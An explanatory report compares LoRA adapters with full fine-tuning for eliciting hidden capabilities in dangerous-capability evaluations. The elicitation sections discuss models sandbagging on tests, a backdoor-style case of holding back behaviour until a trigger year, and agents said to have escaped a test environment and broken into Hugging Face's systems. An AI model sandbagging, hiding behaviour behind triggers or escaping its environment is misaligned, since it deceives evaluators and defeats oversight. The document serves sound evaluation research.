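# Does parameter-efficient fine-tuning elicit as much capability as full fine-tuning?

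## Adapters, full fine-tuning and the search for hidden abilities

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, while parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small set of weights, often newly added ones, and freezes the rest. That small set is called an adapter, and the most common way to make one is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most fine-tuning adapts a general model to a particular task, but researchers who test models for dangerous abilities also use it to find hidden ones. A model can often do more than it shows when simply prompted, and a little training may bring out the rest. These researchers need to know whether an adapter brings out as much as full fine-tuning would, because adapters cost far less to train and are often the only option a hosted service offers.

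### Weights, demonstrations and rewards

A language model takes in a text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It represents the text as vectors, which are lists of some thousands of numbers, and most of its computation consists of multiplying those vectors by rectangular grids of numbers called weight matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns turns one list of 4,096 numbers into another, in which each number is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the first. Most current language models are transformers, which stack dozens of layers. Each layer has attention matrices, which carry information from one position in the text to another through parallel units called attention heads, and larger matrices in a part called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately.

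Training sets a model's weights. The training program runs the model on an example, measures the error, works out which way a small change to each weight would reduce it (the gradient), and moves the weight a small step that way. The learning rate sets the step size. Pretraining repeats this over trillions of tokens of text, and fine-tuning starts from the resulting weights and repeats it over far fewer.

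In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations (answers written by a person or another model) token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a grader or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Demonstrations therefore give feedback on every token, while a reward is often a single number for a whole attempt. Either method can fail to bring out an ability the model has. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that a model may never happen to produce the good behaviour that a reward would reinforce, and that what it learns from demonstrations may not carry over to other problems.

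### LoRA and its relatives

LoRA dates from 2021, when the largest language models had become awkward to fine-tune. Each fine-tuned version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of the time, was another set of 175 billion weights to store and run. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to leave each pretrained matrix W as it was and to learn a correction in the form of two thin matrices, B and A:

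W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, so their product has the same shape as W. The number r is the rank, and α is a constant that the user picks. A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so their product is zero and training begins from exactly the original model. If both started at zero, neither would receive a gradient and neither would change. Dividing by r keeps the first updates about the same size whatever the rank. In the experiments for *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, learning curves for different ranks were so similar early in training that the researchers worried a bug was making their program ignore the rank.

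The 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of the original. A reduces an input vector's 4,096 numbers to 16, and B turns those 16 back into 4,096. The correction can therefore respond to at most 16 directions in the input and change the output along at most 16 directions, however long the training lasts. Raising the rank loosens this limit. At rank 4,096 the limit disappears, but A and B together then have twice as many weights as the matrix they correct.

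Hu and colleagues guessed that the weight changes needed for a new task have a low rank, which would explain why 16 directions could be enough. They based this on earlier findings that fine-tuning can succeed even when it is restricted to a small subspace of the weights. On GPT-3, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices whose full rank was 12,288. Their tasks were fairly narrow (turning questions into database queries, summarising conversations), and they adapted only the attention matrices.

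The main saving is in memory. To train a weight, the computer has to store the weight, its gradient and the running averages used by the optimizer (the routine that updates the weights), often at higher numerical precision than the weight itself. A frozen weight needs no gradient or running averages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory for full fine-tuning of a model with 70 billion weights at more than 560 gigabytes. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed during training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Adapting two of the attention matrices at rank 4 shrank the file stored for each new version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, the user can add the product BA to W once, and the model then runs exactly as fast as the original.

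It is less clear whether LoRA also reduces computation. Thinking Machines Lab calculates that a LoRA training pass takes slightly more than two thirds of the operations of full fine-tuning, because it doesn't require the gradient for W. But He, Ye and colleagues (2026) say in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* that LoRA adds operations in both training and use, most noticeably on a single processor. Hu and colleagues measured faster training with LoRA on GPT-3, at 43.1 tokens per second per processor against 32.5 for full fine-tuning. However, they used many processors at once, and LoRA also reduces the traffic between them, so the speedup doesn't show that LoRA needs fewer operations.

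LoRA has many variants, of which He and colleagues implemented more than 50 and compared 20 in over 3,000 experiments. Plain LoRA matched or beat most of those tested when its settings, especially the learning rate, were well chosen, so results for plain LoRA are a fair guide to how the variants perform.

Other parameter-efficient methods include prefix tuning, which trains a few vectors that go before the input like extra words and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Bias-only tuning changes only the constants that some layers add after multiplying by a matrix. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that the user adds to the model's activations, the intermediate vectors it computes, at a chosen layer. Learned offsets on attention heads are narrower still, since they add a trained vector only to the output of each of a few selected heads.

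### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by eliciting a latent capability or by teaching the model something new. A capability is latent if the model already has the knowledge and skills for it but does not use them when simply asked. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* why the difference matters for safety. A latent capability may take very little data and computing power to elicit, so people with few resources could do it. Teaching a capability the model lacks takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict.

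A model with a latent ability is hard to tell apart from a model without it. The two can get the same score before training, and both scores can rise with more data. Donoway and colleagues show with simple constructed models that early gains are especially misleading, because a model that has learned only the expected answer format improves quickly without acquiring any skill.

METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, gives evaluators a rough way to sort failures. A failure is "spurious" if a bug fix or a small amount of training would remove it on practically any set of tasks. Examples include refusing on ethical grounds and submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left. Failures with no obvious fix, such as bad reasoning about a tricky technical concept, are "real". These guidelines were informed guesses that METR had not confirmed by experiment.

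Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is reasonable if it does not supply the ability itself. For example, it can tell the model to act as a professional translator but cannot include a French–English dictionary. If a reasonable prompt would work but the evaluator does not know it, the ability is hidden from that evaluator.

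Testing by prompts alone can prove that a model has an ability, but a failure is weak evidence that the ability is missing, because a better prompt may exist. Evaluators cannot try every prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe, so the worst behaviour a search finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model could produce. In practice, people have repeatedly brought latent abilities out of models, sometimes long after release, according to Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) in *The Elicitation Game*.

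A model may also sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming on a test of ability. This can happen because the developer trains or instructs the model to do badly, or because of what the model has learned. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, recovered part of the accuracy that models were suppressing on instruction. They did this without training, by setting the outputs of selected attention heads to zero. Fine-tuning is the more general remedy because it rewards the model for doing well, whatever the reason for its earlier failure. METR recommends at least basic fine-tuning before any test, partly because a model tuned to fail one particular evaluation is then harder to pass off as harmless. Also, if outsiders will be able to fine-tune the model, an evaluator who has not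 done so has tested a weaker model than the one those outsiders could produce.

Even so, a model's score after fine-tuning isn't guaranteed to be the most it can achieve. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, lists reasons the score can be too low. Human demonstrations may be worse than what the model could do by its own, inhuman methods, or the training may need more examples than the evaluator has. The score can also be too high if training teaches the model the ability it was meant to reveal. Suppose the test is whether a model can hold back bad behaviour until it sees the year 2024 in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to do this from direct training, so its success would say little about what it could do before.

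### What the dispute is about

One fact about LoRA is beyond argument. Multiplied out, its correction is an ordinary matrix of the same shape as W, and full fine-tuning could in principle arrive at that very matrix. Every LoRA adapter is thus also a possible full update. Whatever score one chooses, the best full update is at least as good as the best adapter. (A trained prefix is a different case, since it adds inputs and leaves the matrices alone, and the argument does not carry over automatically.)

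But training does not find the best update. It takes a limited number of steps from one starting point, on limited data and at a chosen learning rate, and it reduces error on the training examples, which may not be what the evaluator wants to measure. In practice, LoRA can even score higher than full fine-tuning. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, Hu and colleagues report that the small model RoBERTa-base averaged 87.2 with LoRA and 86.4 with full fine-tuning. They took the second figure from earlier work, so this is weak evidence that LoRA is better, but it illustrates that a larger space of possible updates does not guarantee a better result. The two methods also change the model differently. In a reinforcement-learning comparison in *What Broke & Why* (2026), full fine-tuning moved the weights about seven times as far as LoRA did. It also altered the embedding and output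 layers, which turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token probabilities, while LoRA left them unchanged. Researchers disagree about how often such differences cause an evaluator using LoRA to miss an ability that full fine-tuning would have found.

The answer matters to outside auditors because they seldom choose the fine-tuning method. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find that auditors can often only query a model and read its output, and class fine-tuning with the deepest forms of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise describes access beyond plain querying as highly limited. When companies sell fine-tuning as a service, it is commonly LoRA, as *ALTO* (2026) notes of the services from Azure OpenAI, Amazon and Google. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data,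 and Compute. But How Much?*, describe how restricted access can be. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers who had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved. Someone who holds a model's weights, whether published or stolen, faces no such restrictions and can train all of them. If full fine-tuning reaches abilities that adapters miss, an auditor limited to adapters will underestimate what that person can get the model to do.

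*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) still treats the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning as an open question, and there are three main positions on it. Thinking Machines Lab argues that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in most training after pretraining, provided that the adapter covers all the layers and has enough capacity for the information in the data. Others hold that adapters of ordinary size fall short, and *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) gathers several comparisons in which they do. The third position is that the gap depends on whether the model already has the ability, because eliciting an ability takes far less information than teaching it and so needs far less adapter capacity. *Bits That Count* supplies the main evidence for this position.

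## The case that adapters are enough

The argument for adapters began before LoRA, with the question of why fine-tuning works on small datasets. By 2020, researchers routinely fine-tuned models with hundreds of millions of weights on a few thousand labelled examples. Models that large could memorise so few examples, yet the fine-tuned models did well on new ones. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) argued that fine-tuning needs far fewer degrees of freedom than the model has weights, and they measured how many it needs.

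### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of adjustable quantities with which training can still reach a good solution. To estimate it for a model with D weights, Aghajanyan and colleagues wrote the fine-tuned weights as

θ = θ₀ + P(z)

Here θ₀ is the list of pretrained weights, z is a list of d numbers, with d far smaller than D, and P is a fixed random projection that spreads those d numbers over all D weights. Training changes only z, which starts at zero so that the model starts out unchanged. Every weight can still change, but not independently, because each number in z shifts all the weights together in a fixed direction. The researchers repeated the training with different values of d to find the smallest that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of answers right, for example, the target is 76.5%.

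For the language model RoBERTa-Large, about 207 numbers, which fit in less than a kilobyte, were enough to reach the target on a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases. A similar task with about 363,000 training examples took 774. BERT-Base, a smaller and weaker model, needed 1,608 for the first task and 8,030 for the second. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks as pretraining went on. It kept falling, even though the pretraining data did not include those tasks. Larger models also tended to need fewer numbers than smaller ones. The researchers concluded that pretraining works like a compression scheme, in which the description of a new task can get shorter as the model learns more about language.

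These results were among the findings that led Hu and colleagues to guess that a low rank would be enough. Even a rank-1 adapter on a model with 8 billion weights has about 3 million weights, thousands of times as many as RoBERTa-Large needed. But the measurements do not show that adapters match full fine-tuning. A threshold of 90% allows a real gap, and on questions with two possible answers, guessing gets half of them right. The tasks were also classification tasks, in which the model picks a label rather than writing a long answer.

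### The supervised experiments

In September 2025, John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on longer answers. They started from the intuition that it is wasteful to use a terabit of weights to record what a model learns from a megabit or a gigabit of fine-tuning data.

"LoRA Without Regret" compares LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The models were trained for one pass over either Tulu3, which teaches models to follow instructions, or a subset of OpenThoughts3, which contains worked reasoning. The paper measures log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, so a lower loss means that the model predicts the answers better. Log loss gives smooth curves, whereas scores on sampled answers are noisy and specific to one test.

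They also tried a range of learning rates for every condition. LoRA and full fine-tuning work best at very different rates, so a comparison at one shared rate puts one of them at a disadvantage. For each rank, they plotted the lowest loss any learning rate reached at each training step, which compares the two methods at their best.

The loss curves for high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning were nearly the same, with loss falling in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps. Lower-rank adapters followed the same line at first and then learned more slowly, and the lower the rank, the earlier they slowed. On a model with 1 billion weights, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, which the researchers said might be due to random variation.

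This is good evidence that the two methods learn ordinary instruction and reasoning data equally well, but less direct evidence about hidden abilities. Log loss is an average over all tokens, so an ability that matters in only a few answers can have little effect on it. *Practical LoRA Research* (2025), from Baseten, which sells AI infrastructure, also warns that small differences in final loss can accompany significant differences in how well a model does its task.

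### Two conditions and a learning rate

According to Thinking Machines Lab, adapters match full fine-tuning when they are applied to all the layers and have enough capacity for the data. It matters most to adapt the MLP layers, which contain most of the weights, but many researchers had followed Hu and colleagues in adapting only the attention matrices.

Even when both conditions hold, the learning rate has to be right. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works best at about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A formula fitted to learning-rate sweeps on 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a factor of 9.8. For runs of under about 100 steps, the factor seemed closer to 15. Because B starts at zero, changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown, so a short run needs a higher learning rate to make up for the slow start.

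It isn't clear why the factor is ten. Thinking Machines Lab tried to derive it and got the length of the model's vectors divided by 2α. With vectors of 4,096 numbers and the lab's α of 32, that gives 64. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, explain part of the difference by how much one training step changes a layer's output. In full fine-tuning, small changes to the thousands of weights in each row add up, so the best rate falls in proportion to the model's width. In standard LoRA, the change has to pass through the two thin matrices, and in their theory the best rate falls only with the square root of the width. If B starts with random values, A starts at zero and there is no division by r, the theory gives LoRA the same scaling as full fine-tuning. In most of their experiments with that setup, the best rates for the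 two methods matched.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers two model families from 0.6 to 32 billion weights. The best LoRA learning rate was 0.001 at every size, typically about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. An evaluator therefore can't safely multiply the full fine-tuning rate by ten and skip the learning-rate sweep, although using 0.001 throughout reduced performance very little in that study.

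People who hold this position also attribute many of the results against LoRA to the learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, the documentation for its fine-tuning service, says that people often keep their old learning rate when they switch to LoRA and then conclude that LoRA works poorly. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that careless tuning is common, since fewer than 30% of the 64 earlier studies of LoRA methods they reviewed had tuned the learning rate. When they tuned it themselves, plain LoRA and nine variants scored within 1–2% of each other, much as He and colleagues had found. Lee and colleagues did not rerun comparisons with full fine-tuning, so their work shows that an untuned comparison can mislead, but not that LoRA would have won the earlier ones.

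A badly chosen learning rate can also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* compares the two on detecting unsafe prompts. Its planned learning rate turned out to be four times the best one for both methods, which lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points for LoRA but only 0.2 for full fine-tuning.

### The cost of a training step

Thinking Machines Lab's estimate that LoRA needs about two thirds of the computation comes from counting multiplications. Take a square weight matrix with N rows and N columns. Full fine-tuning uses N² multiplications to compute the layer's output, N² to pass the error back to the layer before, and N² to work out the gradient for the matrix itself, which makes 3N² per token. LoRA still needs the first two but replaces the third with work on the thin matrices, which costs 6Nr at rank r. The total is

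2N² + 6Nr

For N = 4,096, training a rank-16 adapter takes 67% as much computation as full fine-tuning, and training a rank-256 adapter takes 79%. These figures exclude attention's computation between positions in the text, which can be large for long texts.

The saving per step is only useful if LoRA doesn't need many more steps. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) includes a small test of this on a model with 0.6 billion weights. LoRA reached the same final training stage as full fine-tuning, but took 1.56 times as many steps at rank 8 and 1.13 times as many at rank 64. In total, it used 5% less computation than full fine-tuning at rank 8 and 15% less at rank 64, so most of the theoretical saving disappeared. Each figure comes from a single run. In their reinforcement-learning experiment, Chen and colleagues found that a step took about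 the same time with either method, but full fine-tuning used more than twice as much memory.

### How much an adapter can hold

A rough calculation can show whether an adapter meets the second condition, enough capacity. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer extra bits it needs to reproduce the text exactly, and the number of bits equals its total log loss on the text. Thinking Machines Lab puts this loss at about 1 bit per token for typical training data. It also uses an earlier estimate by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li that a language model can store about 2 bits per weight. By these estimates, an adapter should have room for a dataset with up to about twice as many tokens as the adapter has weights.

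Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion weights. A rank-256 adapter on all its layers has about 700 million. Adapter size is proportional to rank, so a rank-16 adapter has about 44 million weights, which can hold about 88 million bits at 2 bits per weight.

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes this model on 10,000 demonstrations of 500 tokens each. Those 5 million tokens carry about 5 million bits, or about 6% of the adapter's capacity. A dataset of 300 million tokens carries about 300 million bits, more than three times what the adapter can hold. Raising the rank to 64 would increase the capacity to about 350 million bits. The *LoRA Primer* recommends a more cautious minimum of one adapter weight for every token in the answers. By that rule, the larger dataset needs a rank of about 110, while rank 16 is still ample for the smaller one.

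Later measurements support the figure of 2 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* trained adapters on sequences of random tokens, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048, which comes to 704 bits. The number of bits stored was 704 minus the length to which the trained model could compress the sequence. On a very small model, LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per weight, depending on their rank and the layers they covered, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Rank-1 adapters on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per weight. The capacity of an adapter on an 8-billion-weight model is therefore probably not far below 88 million bits, though the study didn't test models that large. It could be higher, because the totals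 were still rising when training stopped.

However, the calculation is about memorising a dataset, and an evaluator usually wants the model to do well on problems outside it, which requires far less information. Ten thousand solved chemistry problems contain thousands of arbitrary details, such as the order of the steps and the choice of one phrase over another. These all count towards the 5 million bits, but a model that has learned to solve the problems can forget nearly all of the details.

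In one example from the same study, researchers trained an adapter with 2.2 million weights on 2,000 sums of three-digit numbers. Accuracy on new sums rose from 77% to about 95%. The adapter had room for more than 4 million bits, but it stored only about 193 bits specific to the training examples, not counting whatever it learned about addition in general. The model could already do most of the sums, so it had little left to learn.

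Baseten objects to counting bits per token, arguing that what matters is how varied the answers are. It trained a model to write clinical notes, and because these follow a template, it expects a low rank to be enough even with hundreds of thousands of examples. A varied set of mathematical proofs might need a high rank with far fewer examples. Thinking Machines Lab agrees that nobody yet knows how to measure the capacity a real task needs. Its estimate is an upper bound, so capacity should not be the problem for a dataset that fits, and LoRA may still do well on one that doesn't.

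### Why learning starts out the same

Limited capacity can explain why a small adapter eventually falls behind full fine-tuning, but not why it learns as fast before then, since a method with ample capacity could still learn slowly. Thinking Machines Lab suggests an explanation based on *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022).

Suppose that the model takes one small training step on example j. How much does its output on another example, i, change? Each example has its own gradient, taken here for the model's output and not for its error. If the gradients of the two examples point in similar directions, a step that helps with one also helps with the other. If they are at right angles, the step on j does nothing for i. The dot product of the two gradients measures this:

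K(i, j) = gᵢ · gⱼ

The table of these numbers for all pairs of examples is called the kernel. As long as fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, the gradients and the kernel hardly change during training. The kernel then determines what the model learns from each example. Two training methods with the same kernel will produce nearly the same model, even if they change different weights.

LoRA's kernel turns out to be close to that of full fine-tuning. Let Gᵢ be the gradient for a weight matrix W on example i. At the start of LoRA training B is zero, so A has no gradient, and the gradient for B is GᵢAᵀ, apart from a constant. A is random at this point, so GᵢAᵀ is a random projection of the full gradient into a smaller space. By a standard result in mathematics, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection into enough dimensions roughly preserves the dot products between vectors.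 If two examples have similar gradients in full fine-tuning, they also have similar gradients in LoRA. (Malladi and colleagues start with A at zero and B random, but the argument is the same.)

This also helps explain the first condition. The dot product is a sum over all the trained weights, and the layers with the most weights usually contribute most. An adapter that leaves out the MLP layers leaves out most of the sum, so its kernel can be quite different from full fine-tuning's.

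Malladi and colleagues proved the result only for a simpler optimizer than the one most people use and for a large enough rank, so it doesn't by itself explain why rank 1 sometimes works. The proof also assumes that the weights move only slightly. They tested this on 14 language tasks with RoBERTa-base, using 16 or 64 examples for each possible answer, and only 8 of the tasks consistently behaved as the theory requires. In their account, this happens when a good prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, so that the model needs only a small adjustment. The argument is therefore most convincing for abilities the model almost has already, and weaker for long training on something new.

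Thinking Machines Lab takes a similar view of LoRA in general. The *LoRA Primer* says that the low rank is not very important in itself, and that LoRA is best seen as a random projection of the weights that takes little compute. Aghajanyan and colleagues used a similar projection when they trained a few hundred parameters, but LoRA projects each matrix separately and trains far more weights.

### Replications

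Other groups have since repeated parts of the comparison. The closest replication is mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a public code repository. Its author fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 6,400 examples of instruction following, with a separate learning-rate sweep for each condition:

| Method | Best learning rate | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.000025 | 1.8457 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.00025 | 1.8457 |
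| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.00022 | 1.8473 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.00012 | 1.8489 |

The losses for rank 256 and full fine-tuning are the same to four decimal places, and the best learning rates differ by exactly the expected factor of ten. But the test set had only 100 examples, and the training curves were noisy. Even rank 1's loss was only 0.003 higher, and because every rank did about equally well, the experiment can't show much about where LoRA begins to fail.

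Baseten tested a wider range of dataset sizes and measured the quality of the finished answers as well as the loss. It trained Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes, using 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 30,000 examples, and had another language model mark each note on five yes-or-no criteria. Adapters of rank 8 and above kept up with full fine-tuning at every size. Ranks 1 and 4 kept up on the smaller datasets but fell behind at 30,000 examples, which is consistent with the capacity argument. In a separate run with 25,000 examples, each doubling of the rank lowered the final loss by about 0.009, so capacity seems to run out gradually.

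LoRA also came close to full fine-tuning on a task outside language, where the model had more to learn. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (Zimmerman, Bobe et al., 2026) adapted an image model trained on ordinary pictures to find man-made objects in sonar images of the sea floor. Performance was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.300 with its weights frozen, 0.686 with LoRA at rank 4, 0.679 with LoRA at rank 64, and 0.698 with full fine-tuning. The adapters did well even though they covered only the attention layers and so did not meet the first condition.

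Zimmerman and colleagues repeated each training run three times with different random seeds. The difference between LoRA at rank 64 and full fine-tuning was 0.018, with a margin of error of 0.060, so the experiment found no clear gap but could have missed a moderate one. Their earlier single runs had suggested that LoRA matches full fine-tuning only on larger models, but that pattern disappeared when they added the other seeds. Many comparisons of the two methods, including some that favour LoRA, use only a single run.

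Others have replicated Thinking Machines Lab's reinforcement learning experiments, in which even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. In its repository, mlsquare reports the same result on mathematics problems, and Hugging Face shows matching reward curves for a model with 3 billion parameters in its guide to reproducing the lab's work.

### What the position concedes

Thinking Machines Lab accepts that LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning when a dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity, and that this rules it out for training that resembles pretraining. The lab also reports two problems that a higher rank does not fix. LoRA can lose more performance than full fine-tuning when each training step uses a large batch of examples, and adapters on the attention layers alone do worse even with the same number of weights.

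The lab also says that enough capacity does not guarantee efficient learning. In its experiments, LoRA learned as efficiently as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but this result covers only the models and data it tested. The lab can predict roughly when the two methods should match, but it cannot yet predict accurately how far LoRA will fall behind on a given dataset. An evaluator who needs to know the size of that gap for a particular model still has to train it both ways.

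## The case that adapters fall short

An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities wants to know the most a model can do. An adapter may match full fine-tuning on average but fall behind on one hard task, and the evaluator can't detect this from the adapter's score alone. Researchers who doubt adapters cite gaps that remained after careful tuning, mostly where the model had a lot to learn. They also say that an adapter trains differently from a full weight matrix, and that no increase in rank fully removes the difference.

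### Code and mathematics

Many early comparisons that favoured LoRA used small models and classification tasks that are easy for larger ones. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) chose harder tasks, and their results shaped the debate. They trained Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, on code and on mathematics, each in two ways. In continued pretraining, the model learned from up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, either Python files or mathematical web pages. In instruction tuning, it learned from questions with answers, totalling 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics.

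The researchers set LoRA up to do well. Their adapters covered all the layers, and each method had its own learning-rate sweep. They scored code on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests, and mathematics on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. These are the best scores for full fine-tuning and for rank 256, the highest rank they tried:

| Training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
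|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Code, instruction tuning | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 64.2% | 63.4% |

In continued pretraining, the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning grew with the amount of data. On code, LoRA needed 20 billion tokens to roughly match full fine-tuning with 4 billion. Thinking Machines Lab also rules out LoRA for this kind of training.

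The instruction-tuning results are harder to explain by capacity. Rank 256 kept up with full fine-tuning on code, but most LoRA studies use ranks between 8 and 64. After four passes over the code dataset, rank 64 scored 41.7% and rank 16 scored 35.8%. By the estimate of 2 bits per weight, a rank-64 adapter on this model has about four times the capacity the dataset needs, yet it scored 8 points below full fine-tuning. On mathematics, rank 64 came much closer to full fine-tuning, scoring 62.4%. Biderman and colleagues suggest that word problems in English are more like the pretraining text than code is, so the model had to change less.

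Adapters also took longer to train. Full fine-tuning reached 64.1% on mathematics after two passes over the data, while the rank-256 adapter peaked at 63.4% after eight.

Some of the gap may disappear if an evaluator can sample many answers. Biderman and colleagues sampled up to 256 answers per problem from the code models and counted a problem as solved if any answer passed. Full fine-tuning beat rank 256 with fewer than 64 samples, but the two performed equally well with more. Full fine-tuning apparently made correct programs more likely without increasing the number of problems the model could solve at all.

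Later work narrowed these findings but did not overturn them. In Thinking Machines Lab's tests of newer models, high-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning on instruction and reasoning data. Low-rank adapters kept improving slowly, so longer training might recover part of what a low rank loses. However, the lab measured log loss on the training data, while Biderman and colleagues measured whether programs ran correctly, so the lab's results don't show that rank 16 or 64 would have been enough for code. Even in 2024, the result depended on the data. When Biderman and colleagues trained on Tülu-v2-mix, a broad mixture of instructions and conversations, the lower ranks also matched full fine-tuning in chat quality, mathematics and general knowledge.

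### The rank of a full update

Biderman and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap in the weights. They used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part takes the input's component along the direction v, multiplies it by the number σ, and outputs the result along the direction u. The directions are called singular vectors and the multipliers singular values. The parts are ordered from largest σ to smallest. The rank of a matrix is the number of parts with σ above zero, so a rank-16 adapter has at most 16 such parts.

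"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" subtracted the original weights from the fully fine-tuned ones and calculated the rank needed to capture 90% of the change, measured by squared singular values. In the code pretraining runs, this rank was 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter. It was already that high at the first checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, and it rose with further training. The MLP matrices needed a higher rank than the attention matrices.

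This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues' guess that a new task needs only a low-rank change. But Biderman and colleagues point out that full fine-tuning may produce a high-rank change even where a low-rank one would work. They could produce a similar spread of singular values by adding a little random noise to a weight matrix, so a high rank does not show that all the extra rank is useful. They also measured only continued pretraining, and the ranks might be lower in instruction tuning.

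A later experiment suggests that the rank of the full update is a poor guide to the rank an adapter needs. In *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to turn questions into database queries. In the typical matrix, about 60% of the full update lay outside its 128 largest components, yet a rank-8 adapter scored 73.95%, against 74.81% for full fine-tuning. Cutting the finished full update to rank 128 lowered its score by 1.70 points, about twice the gap between the rank-8 adapter and full fine-tuning. Training at low rank from the start can evidently find a solution that cutting down a full update does not.

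### Intruder dimensions

Two models can also reach the same score with quite different weights. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. They used RoBERTa-base models they had fine-tuned on six classification tasks, and the Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on code and mathematics.

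For each matrix, they took the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values after fine-tuning and compared each one with every singular vector of the original matrix. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. If a vector's similarity to all the original ones is below a chosen threshold, they call it an intruder dimension. It is a strong new direction that resembles none of the old ones. (No vector can be at right angles to all the original singular vectors, because together they span the whole space. But a vector spread evenly over 4,096 directions has a similarity of only 1/64 with each.)

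Full fine-tuning produced almost no intruder dimensions, even at thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. It mostly made small adjustments to existing singular vectors. LoRA produced many intruder dimensions on Llama-2-7B at ranks up to 256, and their singular values grew during training. At rank 2,048, the model trained on mathematics had none, and its weights looked much like those from full fine-tuning.

Intruder dimensions cause forgetting, which Shuttleworth and colleagues measured in RoBERTa as a higher loss on text from the pretraining data. Across a learning-rate sweep, this loss had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of intruder dimensions. To test for causation, they weakened the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix after training. In one Llama-2-7B model with a rank-256 adapter for mathematics, reducing these dimensions to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and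 lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening ordinary singular vectors of similar size made the forgetting worse.

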